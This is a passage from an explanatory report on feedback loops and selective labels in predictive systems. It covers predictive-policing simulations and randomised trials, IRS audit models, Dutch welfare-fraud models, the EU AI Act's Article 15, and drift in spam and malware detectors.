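Such a rule makes more patrols produce more records, so the simulations are more useful for showing how quickly different models respond to the extra records, and how much reports weaken the effect. Evidence that real records follow enforcement has to come from elsewhere. Isaac describes a study of New York, where police began to focus on minor offences in the early 1990s. Arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Over the same period, arrests by officers assigned to public housing rose from none to 3,769, while arrests by transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57 in 2003. Marijuana use is unlikely to have changed enough to explain these shifts.

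In all four simulations, patrols do not deter offenders, although deterrence is the main reason PredPol exists. The deterrence needed to stop the record from growing depends on the discovery rule. Under Lum and Isaac's rule, crime in targeted cells would have to fall by 17%, because 1.2 × 0.83 is about 1. Under the Baltimore rule with reports, one officer raises the recorded share of crimes from 40% to 70%, so crime would have to fall by 43%. Without reports, police record more crime in a patrolled neighbourhood than in an unpatrolled one unless the patrols stop crime completely.

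Some simulations do let people respond. In *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a model of Bolivia, hotspot policing lowers crime in the hotspots but moves some of it elsewhere. Victims' willingness to report depends on trust in institutions and on witness protection. The model tracks crimes and reports separately, so an increase in reports doesn't automatically count as an increase in crime. Its designers still had to choose which responses to include and the direction of each.

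### Does policing change how much people report?

In the Baltimore simulation, every crime is equally likely to be reported, however many officers are nearby. Real reporting varies between places. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* describes research from Kensington in which racially mixed communities were less willing to report crime, and police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents. Those differences would bias a prediction, but they would affect the feedback loop only if policing changes them.

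Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities by the economist Steven Levitt, in which a 10% increase in police officers per person was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household larceny. More police could therefore lead to more reported incidents as well as more discovered ones, which would reinforce the feedback loop. The increase is small, however, and a comparison of whole cities may not apply to extra patrols in one neighbourhood.

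The best-known evidence of non-reporting comes from Milwaukee, Wisconsin, where police officers beat Frank Jude. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk estimated in 2016 that, after news of the beating was published, people across the city made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls than they otherwise would have, with the strongest effect in Black neighbourhoods. In a 2020 reply, Michael Zoorob argued that the drop depended on an outlier in the last week of the data and was not statistically significant without that week. Both papers concern one notorious case of violence, and routine patrols could affect calls quite differently.

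The effect of non-reporting also depends on the model's training data. Suppose one officer detects half of the crimes in a Baltimore neighbourhood, but the officer's presence lowers reporting from 40% of crimes to 30%. The recorded share of crimes would fall only from 70% to 65%, and the neighbourhood would still look riskier than an unpatrolled one with the same amount of crime. A model trained only on victims' reports would instead estimate a quarter less crime there and start sending patrols elsewhere.

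## Randomised trials of predictive policing

Simulations of predictive policing rely on assumptions about how patrols affect crime and crime records. A trial can measure some of these effects, because the places or times in which officers follow the predictions are randomly assigned. Police in Los Angeles, Shreveport, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh have taken part in such trials. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether prediction reduces crime, so most of the evidence on feedback is indirect.

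### Algorithm against analyst in Los Angeles and Kent

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, by Mohler, Short and colleagues, compared the algorithm behind PredPol with crime analysts, the police staff who map crime and suggest where to patrol. In three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, the algorithm and an analyst each chose 20 boxes, 150 metres square, usually for every 12-hour shift. A random draw then decided which map officers got that day. The maps looked alike, and officers didn't know there were two kinds. They patrolled the boxes when they had time between calls. Counting each division separately, the trial covered 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days between November 2011 and January 2013.

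In Kent, England, the algorithm and an analyst spent 58 days predicting where crime would occur, but police sent no one to the predicted locations, so the test measured only the accuracy of the predictions.

The Los Angeles predictions covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and the Kent predictions also covered criminal damage, violence and robbery. Analysts could use any information. The Los Angeles analysts mostly relied on crimes from the last few days, while the Kent analyst concentrated on places linked to known offenders. The table shows the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes when officers had not been sent there.

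| | Algorithm | Analyst | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The algorithm was 1.4 to 2.2 times as accurate as the analysts, with its biggest lead in Southwest. But choosing the boxes with the most crimes in the past week would have caught 2.9% of crimes there, more than the analyst did.

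The paper's best-known result is that patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by 7.4%. Mohler and colleagues got this figure by relating each day's crime to the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not by comparing algorithm days with analyst days. They found about one crime fewer per 1,000 minutes on algorithm days. At the average amount of patrol, that means 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division than with no patrols in the boxes. The effect on analyst days was about half as large and not statistically significant. But the time officers spent in the boxes wasn't randomised. A day with a lot of crime would leave them less time between calls, so crime and patrol time could move in opposite directions even if patrols deterred nobody.

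Comparing the randomised days directly gives a much smaller difference. In the published totals, Foothill had 346 crimes on algorithm days and 347 on analyst days, and Southwest had 981 and 986. In North Hollywood, the daily rate was 2% lower on algorithm days. Overall, crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days, and chance could easily produce a gap of 3% either way. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, accept that the data are too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

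Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three more of the 2015 paper's seven authors sat on its board of advisers. The other two worked for the police forces in the trial. The paper discloses the PredPol ties. These ties are a reason to rely on the randomised comparison more than on the 7.4% figure, though they don't make the results wrong.

### Arrests by ethnic group

Brantingham and colleagues used the Los Angeles trial to test whether the algorithm led to racially biased arrests. They counted arrests across each division, scaling up North Hollywood's count for its 70 algorithm days to match its 82 analyst days.

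| Black / Latino / white arrests | Analyst days | Algorithm days |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 117 / 700 / 199 | 118 / 756 / 218 |
| North Hollywood | 241 / 927 / 446 | 228 / 880 / 423 |
| Southwest | 1,887 / 843 / 110 | 1,818 / 811 / 73 |

A Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which is used to detect a consistent difference across several groups of data (here the three divisions), gave a p-value of 0.70. Differences this large would therefore be unsurprising if the choice of map had no effect on the ethnic mix.

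In Southwest, though, arrests of white people fell by a third on algorithm days, while arrests of Black and Latino people fell by about 4%. The paper reports no sign that the effect differed between divisions (p = 0.94), but that figure seems to come from comparing only Black with Latino arrests. Including arrests of white people gives a p-value of about 0.24, so the drop may be due to chance.

The division-wide test would also be unlikely to detect bias inside the boxes, because only 6% of arrests on algorithm days happened there. Foothill had 33 arrests in the boxes on analyst days and 61 on algorithm days, North Hollywood had 34 and 57, and Southwest had 102 and 208. Across the divisions combined, arrests of Black people in the boxes were 2.2 times as high on algorithm days as on analyst days, compared with 1.7 times for Latino people and 1.6 times for white people. The gap is partly because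 Southwest, where most of the people arrested were Black, had the largest increase. A separate test on the boxes found no significant ethnic difference (p = 0.40).

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the near-doubling to the algorithm's choice of places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were lower on algorithm days in Foothill (8.5% against 14.9%) and not significantly different in the other two divisions. However, their crime counts look too high. They report 714 crimes in Foothill's boxes, which covered 0.4% of the division, but the 2015 paper's figures imply only about 630 crimes of all types in the whole division on those days. Their conclusion still holds when using the 2015 paper's target crimes, which were also about 1.9 times as common in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts'.

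The adjusted rate helps show whether officers arrested people more readily in the algorithm's boxes. The raw count matters more for a feedback loop, because a model trained on arrest counts would have received nearly twice as many records from the algorithm's boxes as from the analysts'.

Arrests also make up only about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops or searches and did not test whether arrests were already biased before the trial.

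### Too few districts and too few crimes

In *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), the research institute RAND assessed a seven-month trial in Louisiana. Three districts used a model to decide where to send officers working overtime, and three sent them to places where property crimes had recently clustered. Compared with the same months a year earlier, property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district with the model and 24 without it.

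The difference was not significant, and the design made a convincing result almost impossible. Police randomised districts within two blocks, one of four districts and one of two, which allowed only 12 possible assignments, so even the most favourable outcome had a one in 12 chance of arising by luck. Commanders also differed in how they used the predictions, and the monthly hours officers spent on the programme fell by more than 60%. Two districts under one commander had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts in the first four months, but the gain disappeared as the hours fell.

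Shreveport's model used juvenile arrests and calls about disorder as well as past property crime, so patrols could influence its inputs. The predicted hotspots barely changed from month to month, and some officers said they already knew the locations. A feedback loop could explain this, as could crime that stays in the same streets. RAND's evaluation had no measure that could distinguish these explanations.

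Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, tested HunchLab, in which they had no financial interest. They randomised 20 police districts to four conditions. Control districts policed as usual. In the second condition, officers were told at roll call about the day's three predicted boxes. The third added a marked car that patrolled the boxes for an eight-hour shift, and the fourth used an unmarked car instead. The first three-month phase targeted property crime, and the second targeted violence.

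Property crime was 31% lower with marked cars than with ordinary policing, but the plausible range ran from a 73% reduction to a 78% increase. The other two conditions made little difference. The main problem was that there were few crimes to prevent. Across all five control districts, the predicted boxes and surrounding blocks had only 68 property crimes in total in the first phase and 24 violent crimes in the second. More precise predictions make this problem worse, because smaller areas and shorter periods contain fewer crimes.

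HunchLab chose its boxes partly at random, because officers in another city had found it boring to keep returning to the same places. A police force could use this randomness to correct its records for unequal search rates if it logged each box's probability of being chosen and where officers went. Philadelphia's police had no complete record of where officers went, because their cars had no automatic location tracking.

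### Patrols with almost no arrests in Pittsburgh

Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, divided each of Pittsburgh's six police zones in half. For a year, officers received predicted hotspots for homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault in only one half of each zone at a time, starting with a randomly chosen half and switching every week. The researchers chose half of the hotspots using a one-year average of past crimes and the rest using a neural network designed to detect short-term increases. In earlier tests on historical data, the simple average had predicted best for small areas, while an aftershock model similar to PredPol's had done relatively poorly.

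Treated hotspots got about 13 proactive patrols a week, compared with two in untreated ones. Unlike the Los Angeles trial, this trial therefore compared predicted places with and without much extra patrolling. Treated hotspots had about 71 serious violent crimes, 25% fewer than the roughly 95 in untreated ones. On those counts alone, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The paper reports stronger statistical evidence from a model that uses the number of patrols each hotspot received, which officers decided for themselves. In that model, foot patrols were associated with less crime, but car patrols weren't.

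Fitzpatrick and colleagues also report no evidence that the patrols led to excessive arrests of minorities. During more than 24,000 patrols, officers made four arrests, two for minor drug offences and two after emergency calls about domestic disturbances. Four arrests are far too few to compare ethnic groups, and the count leaves out stops that ended without an arrest.

The low number of arrests is more informative about feedback, because patrols like these would add almost nothing to arrest records. Pittsburgh's policy was for officers to talk to residents and avoid strict enforcement of minor offences. Officers' conduct at a hotspot may therefore affect the feedback loop as much as the software that sends them there.

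### Deterrence and displacement

The Pittsburgh trial provides the strongest evidence that patrols in predicted places deter crime. Violent crime was also 8.6% lower in cells next to treated hotspots, a weakly significant difference that is evidence against displacement to the next street. Displacement over longer distances is harder to rule out. The 24 crimes apparently prevented were only 1.6% of the city's yearly total, so the same number spread across other neighbourhoods would have been too few to notice.

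The Philadelphia researchers also checked whether crimes were postponed until the patrols had left. In the eight hours after marked cars finished their shift, property crime was about 40% less likely than in control districts, but this result wasn't statistically significant either. Mohler and colleagues measured crime across whole divisions, so they still counted crimes that moved to another street in the same division. Their results were too imprecise to show whether any crimes had moved.

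The Los Angeles data also allow a rough check on the simulations' main assumption, that patrols add incidents to the record. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of recorded crime when officers used the analyst's map, and 3.9% when they used the algorithm's. Mohler and colleagues interpret the drop as deterrence. If patrols had mainly uncovered extra crimes, the share should have risen. But the percentages represent only 46 and 38 crimes, too few to rule out even the 20% increase that Lum and Isaac assumed.

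### Why the trials do not refute the simulations

The Los Angeles trial compared an algorithm with analysts who read the same crime records. If past policing has made one neighbourhood look twice as risky as it is, the algorithm and the analysts may both send too many officers there. Arrests by ethnic group will then look similar on days when the algorithm was used and days when the analysts were, even if both sets of arrests are biased.

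Randomising by day also mixed the training data, because the algorithm retrained every morning on the past 365 days of records, including crimes from analyst days. If an algorithm day distorted the record, both the algorithm and the analyst would use the distorted record the next morning, so comparing them would not reveal the distortion. Pittsburgh's weekly swaps create the same problem. No trial checked whether a model's own patrols had made its later training data less accurate.

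The trials were also short. The Los Angeles trial lasted 167 to 239 days, depending on the division, so even at the end, 35% to 54% of the algorithm's training data was from before the trial.

The algorithm also predicted crimes that victims mostly report. The urn model implies only a weak feedback loop for such crimes, so the Los Angeles results are compatible with it. Brantingham and colleagues similarly limit their conclusion, writing that pessimism may be warranted if police predict arrests or offences over which officers have more discretion.

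### A trial that would test the loop

A trial of the feedback loop would need to keep each district's training data separate. Researchers could randomise 40 districts, with gaps between them to limit displacement, and keep each in the same group for at least three years. With a one-year training window, replacing the records from before the trial would take the first year. In half of the districts, a model would retrain on everything recorded in its own district, including what officers found on the patrols it directed. In the other half, an identical model would retrain on records corrected for where officers had gone. Both groups would have the same number of officers with the same instructions, send some patrols at random, and log every visit.

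The main outcome would be the gap between each model's estimate of where crime happens and a measure that doesn't depend on policing, such as hospital records for assaults or household surveys for burglary and drug use. If the gap widened only in the first group, that would be evidence of a self-reinforcing loop, while a narrowing there would suggest self-correction. Drug offences would give the clearest test, because the loop for burglary may be too weak to detect.

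RAND's researchers recommend that future studies consider how offenders' responses could change the accuracy of forecasts, according to a summary by America's National Institute of Justice, which funded the Shreveport trial. Repeated surveys would help, because they could show whether crime itself had changed. They could also record whether victims had called the police, which would distinguish deterrence from non-reporting.

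The surveys would be expensive. If 10% of households in a district are burgled each year, a survey of 500 households estimates that rate to within about 2.6 percentage points. Averaging over 20 districts reduces the margin to 0.6 points, but requires surveying 10,000 households a year in each group. The trial also poses an ethical problem, since a harmful loop would subject some residents to years of misdirected patrols. Researchers could limit this harm by agreeing in advance to stop the trial if the gap exceeds a set size.

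## Records from tax audits and welfare-fraud checks

Several tax agencies carry out random audits every year, checking cases chosen by chance regardless of the classifier's output. Police forces rarely patrol places chosen this way. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most of the returns it audits because something about them looks suspicious, but its National Research Program also audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year.

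How much evasion targeted audits record depends heavily on the agency's staffing. IRS audit revenue fell 35%, from $10.0 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $6.5 billion in fiscal year 2025, largely because the agency lost staff, according to the trade publication CFO Brew. Evasion itself is very unlikely to have fallen by a third in a year.

### How the random sample works

According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), the IRS draws the sample by dividing taxpayers into groups by income and the tax credits they claim, then picking returns at random within each group. Examiners check almost every line of these returns, whereas targeted audits usually look at a few issues.

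Suppose the IRS randomly audits 2,000 out of 1,000,000 low earners and finds that 400 underpaid. It also randomly audits 2,000 out of 100,000 high earners and finds that 600 underpaid. Each audited low earner represents 500 people and each audited high earner represents 50, so about 200,000 low earners and 30,000 high earners underpay. The estimate includes people whom no classifier would have selected, because everyone had a known chance of an audit. Researchers can also run a new classifier on the sample to see which underpayers it would have missed.

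The IRS uses this sample to train the Discriminant Function system, a model that scores returns for targeted audits. It does not train the model on those targeted audits, so the returns that the model selects never become its training examples. The results of targeted audits still influence how the IRS divides taxpayers into groups for sampling, but weighting should correct for this.

Random selection removes the effect of unequal search rates, but examiners still miss some evasion. Kasper and Alm cite early work by Feinstein, who estimated that senior examiners detect about half of all evasion. The IRS therefore makes a large statistical correction when it estimates the tax gap, the difference between taxes owed and taxes paid on time. The gap was $496 billion a year in 2014–2016, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024). This method corrects the national total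 but not the labels on individual returns. If examiners miss more evasion among the rich, a model trained on the sample will underestimate evasion by the rich.

### Predicting whether people underpay, or how much

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014 to study how the choice of model affects different income groups. In the sample, underpayment of more than $200 became more common as income rose, and the average underpayment was largest in the top tenth by income. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other income group except people earning nearly $1 million.

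Black and colleagues trained several models on three quarters of the sample and tested them on the rest. Each model selected the 0.644% of taxpayers with the highest scores, equivalent to about 1.1 million audits a year nationally.

| Model | Predicts | Revenue per year | Audits finding $200 or less | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis (similar to the IRS's method) | Whether someone underpaid | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
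| Random forest (more flexible) | Whether someone underpaid | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | How much they underpaid | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The random forest that predicts whether someone underpaid has the highest hit rate but raises the least money. It selects nobody from the top fifth of incomes, because underpayment by high earners is harder to predict and they rarely get the highest probabilities. If one taxpayer has a 95% chance of owing an extra $600 and another has a 40% chance of owing an extra $20,000, this model selects the first. The model that predicts amounts selects the second, because the expected underpayment is $8,000 rather than $570.

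Black and colleagues also tried to make the first random forest give underpayers at every income level the same chance of an audit. This worked much less well than changing what the model predicts. Revenue fell to $0.69 billion, and the model still selected too few of the highest earners.

But predicting how much people underpaid leads to expensive audits, and the IRS spent only about $125 million a year on the audits whose costs Black and colleagues estimated. If it audited the highest-scored returns until that money ran out, it would collect $2.2 billion with the model that predicts amounts and $3.7 billion with the one that predicts whether someone underpaid. If it instead ranked returns by expected revenue per dollar of audit cost, it would audit low earners almost exclusively. An audit in the top income tenth can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest audits.

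Audits of low earners are cheap partly because the IRS does most of them by post and treats a missing reply as non-compliance. Many involve the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to people with low or moderate earnings. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75% of postal EITC audits ended in a finding of non-compliance because the letter was undeliverable or the reply was missing or insufficient. A model trained on those results would partly predict who doesn't answer letters, and an agency that used it to choose audits would then audit those people more often.

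### Racial disparity without a feedback loop

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, analysed 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 targeted audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so they used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black. They calculated the disparity in two ways, one of which tends to understate it and the other to overstate it. North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, supported this pattern. The true disparity should therefore lie between the two results, which put the audit rate for Black taxpayers at 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate for everyone else.

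Most of the disparity came from audits of EITC claimants. Black claimants were more likely to face an audit than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of returns:

| Returns selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| By the IRS in practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
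| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The disparity reverses when the model predicts total underpayment instead of overclaimed credits. The choice between predicting an amount and predicting a probability matters a lot for income, but it does not seem to drive the racial gap. Credits depend heavily on children, and examiners found wrongly claimed dependants on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

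Prediction errors probably widen the gap further, since predicted overclaims give a larger disparity than actual ones. The birth records the IRS uses to check claims are more likely to lack the father's details when the person claiming the child is Black.

Targeting total underpayment would find much more money but would raise the cost of auditing the same number of EITC claimants almost tenfold. Auditing a return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns.

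A feedback loop isn't needed to explain any of this. Elzayn and colleagues trained their models on random audits, so past targeting could not have affected which returns had labels, and the credit model's audit rates were still close to the actual ones. They also found comparable disparities in 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018. An escalating loop should have widened the gap over those years, although a loop that had already settled would also have left it stable. The IRS keeps the details of its EITC selection process confidential, so a loop may still contribute.

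### Raising revenue while measuring evasion

Random audits find less money than targeted ones and burden more honest taxpayers. Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and estimate the average underpayment. They treated the random sample from 2006 to 2014 as if it were the whole population, so they knew the correct answer for every return. Each year, a method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and the results arrived a year later. For the first two years the returns were chosen at random, and after that they retrained the model on the returns it had selected.

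| Method | Underpayment found | Average error (bias) | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Henderson and colleagues came closest to testing the loop on real audit results. A model retrained on its own selections misestimated the average underpayment by 16%, yet it found as much money as any other method. They suggest that the model's errors, along with changes in the returns from year to year, happened to add enough variety. They warn that this might not happen in a larger population.

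Adaptive bin sampling groups tax returns by predicted underpayment, chooses more often from the groups with higher predictions, and picks at random within each group. Inverse-probability weighting then makes the estimate of underpayment across all returns unbiased.

The typical error, which combines bias and standard deviation, is about 25% for adaptive bin sampling, 19% for choosing only the highest predictions and 10% for adding some random audits to the highest predictions. Adaptive bin sampling is unbiased but the least accurate of the three with only 600 audits. Its error is random and shrinks as audits increase, so it would fall to about 5% with 15,000 audits a year. Extra audits might do little to reduce the other methods' bias. Henderson and colleagues add that many public agencies need estimates that are guaranteed to be unbiased, which only the methods based on known selection probabilities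 provide.

The simulation replays old returns, so the taxpayers in it cannot react to being audited.

### How taxpayers respond to an audit

Random audits select taxpayers by chance, so comparing audited taxpayers with those not audited shows how an audit changes later behaviour. A rise in reported tax is money the agency receives, whereas studies of predictive policing have to infer deterrence from crime records.

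Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, followed taxpayers in a British random-audit programme covering more than 53,000 returns. Audited taxpayers reported more tax for five years afterwards, and the effect lasted longer for stable sources of income. This additional tax made up 60–65% of the revenue from an audit. An Italian study, *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers*, cites a 2019 version of the British paper in which reported tax rose by up to 26%.

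In the United States, *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) studied random audits from 2006 to 2009. According to the Italian study, these audits raised reported wages by an average of 0.4% over three years and reported self-employment income by 7.5%. Employers report wages to the IRS, so employees can hide little of them. The effect faded quickly when nobody else reported the income to the IRS, and people with volatile incomes soon went back to their old behaviour. The largest responses may therefore be among the shortest. In *The Effects of IRS Audits on EITC Claimants* (2018), the same team found much larger increases in reported income among audited EITC claimants than among those who were not audited.

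Studies disagree about how people behave after an audit finds nothing wrong. Advani and colleagues found that only people caught making errors changed their behaviour. Gemmell and Ratto (2012), in *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits*, also used random British audits and found that people judged compliant became less compliant afterwards, possibly because some had been evading tax and learned that an examiner could miss it. A model trained on those audits would label these people as honest when they had started to evade more.

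These results may not apply to most audits. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier research mostly covered random face-to-face audits or postal audits of a single issue. According to Elzayn and colleagues, about 70% of recent US audits were postal, and an average postal audit costs $564, compared with $6,418 for a face-to-face one. People may learn something quite different from a letter about one credit than from a line-by-line examination.

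A taxpayer's response to an audit also affects labels in later years. Suppose a trader hides £10,000 of income, gets caught, and hides £4,000 a year afterwards. In a model that predicts whether people underpay, the trader's label stays positive, while in one that predicts amounts, it falls by 60%. The original label becomes out of date because the audit that produced it changed the trader's behaviour, but it remains useful for predicting what similar traders do if nobody has audited them.

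At normal audit rates, these changes hardly affect the population as a whole. The IRS audits about 0.5% of taxpayers a year, so at most 2.5% have had an audit in the past five years. Among Black EITC claimants, an audit rate of 3% could bring the figure to 15%. Even in that group, the direct effect of past audits would correct a model's predictions only slowly. The studies compare audited with unaudited taxpayers, so they cannot detect a deterrent effect that hearing about audits has on both groups.

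### Welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

The Dutch city of Rotterdam trained a welfare-fraud model on 12,707 past investigations. From 2017 to 2021, the city scored about 30,000 welfare recipients with the model and used the scores to help choose whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and published their analysis as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' notes. Being a woman or speaking little Dutch could raise a person's score. Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021 after the city's court of audit warned about biased outcomes.

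Training on past investigations can distort the comparison between groups in either direction. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups break the rules. Caseworkers investigate many people in group A on weak suspicion and find violations in 20% of cases. They investigate people in group B only after strong tips and find violations in 50%. A model trained only on the investigated cases could overestimate group B's risk unless its inputs include the tips. A model that treats everyone who wasn't investigated as innocent could overestimate group A's risk, because caseworkers investigated more of its members.

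Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Guo, Geiger and Braun describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city consulted outside experts, limited the model to 15 inputs and left out characteristics such as nationality. The first version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. Developers then changed how much each past case counted in training, which reduced the disparity in their tests.

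In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had but was no better at finding applications with problems, and the city abandoned it. Reweighting can balance the cases that caseworkers investigated, but it cannot supply results for people they never investigated. That may explain why the correction did not carry over to new applicants, although differences between old and new applications could also explain it.

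Neither city's experience demonstrates a feedback loop. Under the ratchet effect, a model's bias grows from one retraining to the next, so finding bias at one point in time is not evidence of the effect. Rotterdam's model was trained on selected cases and influenced later selections, which made a loop possible, but the published analysis does not track how the bias changed across retrainings. Amsterdam ended its pilot before Smart Check could be trained on cases it had selected.

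### The duty to limit feedback loops in EU law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must address any such loop with suitable measures.

It is unclear whether a model that an agency retrains by hand once a year "continues to learn" in this sense. Article 10 partly fills this gap by requiring developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for possible bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

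The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A welfare model like Rotterdam's would probably count as high-risk. The list also includes several police uses, including some assessments of a person's risk of offending, but not software that only predicts where crime will happen. Under the Act's recitals, systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. The entry on creditworthiness excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. Many of the classifiers most exposed to selective labels may therefore fall outside Article 15.

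These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028. A city that deployed a new welfare model in 2026 would not yet have to comply with Article 15.

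## Measured drift in malware and payment-fraud detectors

Security data are better than tax records for studying evasion. Tax records can show that people report more income after an audit, but they rarely show how people conceal income. Researchers can keep a dated copy of a malicious program and run any detector on it years later, whereas they cannot repeat a past patrol. They can also label many programs long after release, once analysts have examined them. Attackers can often test their work before releasing it. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner detects them.

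### The spam game of 2004

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that existing machine-learning methods for data that change over time did not allow the change to depend on the classifier. The paper modelled spam filtering as a game in which a spammer loses some utility by altering each email and the filter tries to anticipate the alterations, an early form of strategic classification.

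One experiment used 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails from a linguistics mailing list. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam emails. When simulated spammers could add up to 20 words to each email, it missed all 481. A filter designed to account for the additions missed 93 and wrongly blocked no legitimate emails.

That result assumes each side knows the other's costs and methods. Dalvi and colleagues admitted this assumption was unlikely to hold in practice, and a later review, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), calls it unrealistic for security.

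The game between the spammers and the filter never settled, even after many rounds. Spammers added words typical of legitimate email, so the retrained filter stopped treating those words as a sign that a message was legitimate. Spammers then dropped the words, and the next retraining made the filter treat them as a good sign again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, much as the model's did in the poacher example.

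### Accuracy with and without new labels

The usual defence against drift is active learning. Each month, experts label a small selection of new samples, and the operator retrains the detector with those labels.

Using 50,090 malicious and 40,803 harmless Windows programs, Saul and colleagues trained a malware detector on those first seen by September 2019 and tested it on those from the next 12 months. The detector used static features, which can be read without running a file, such as its size and the functions it imports. Without new labels, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year. F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

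| Average over the test months | Malware caught | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Static detector, no new labels | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Static detector, 1% of the previous month's programs labelled | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Trident, no new labels | 96.4% | 0.03% |

A sample of one per cent, only about 66 programs a month, cut the share of missed malware by a third. Saul and colleagues chose the programs at random, and cite earlier work on the same data in which random choice did about as well as more complicated methods. Random choice also avoids selective labels, as random tax audits do.

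Trident combines a static detector with rules that a large language model writes from reports of what malware does when it runs. The language model also classifies each program directly, and Trident uses the majority result. Malware developers can change how a program looks more easily than what it does, which probably explains why Trident stays accurate without new labels.

The language model's training data ran to January 2025, so it may have included information about 2020 malware that no defender had in 2019. As a check, Saul and colleagues wrote new rules from malware first seen in 2026, and these rules caught 93.9% of other malware from that year. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the rules' accuracy, but it doesn't test whether they stay accurate over time.

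Saul and colleagues also separate malware families that were in the training data from families that appeared later:

| Static detector, no new labels | October 2019 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, familiar families | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| Missed, new families | 50.3% | 27.0% |
| New families' share of malware | 3.4% | 15.1% |

These figures imply that the detector missed 5.2% of all malware in the first test month and 17.1% in the last. About four fifths of the increase came from known families, although Saul and colleagues put more emphasis on new ones. Developers were releasing versions of known malware that differed in the features the detector used. Deliberate evasion would have this effect, but routine software updates can also change those features by accident.

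### Active learning under attack

When attackers disguise their programs, retraining could correct the detector if experts label some of the disguised ones. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested this with 224,965 Android apps from Google's app store. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, then updated it every month from January 2022 with labels for the 400 apps it was least certain about. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

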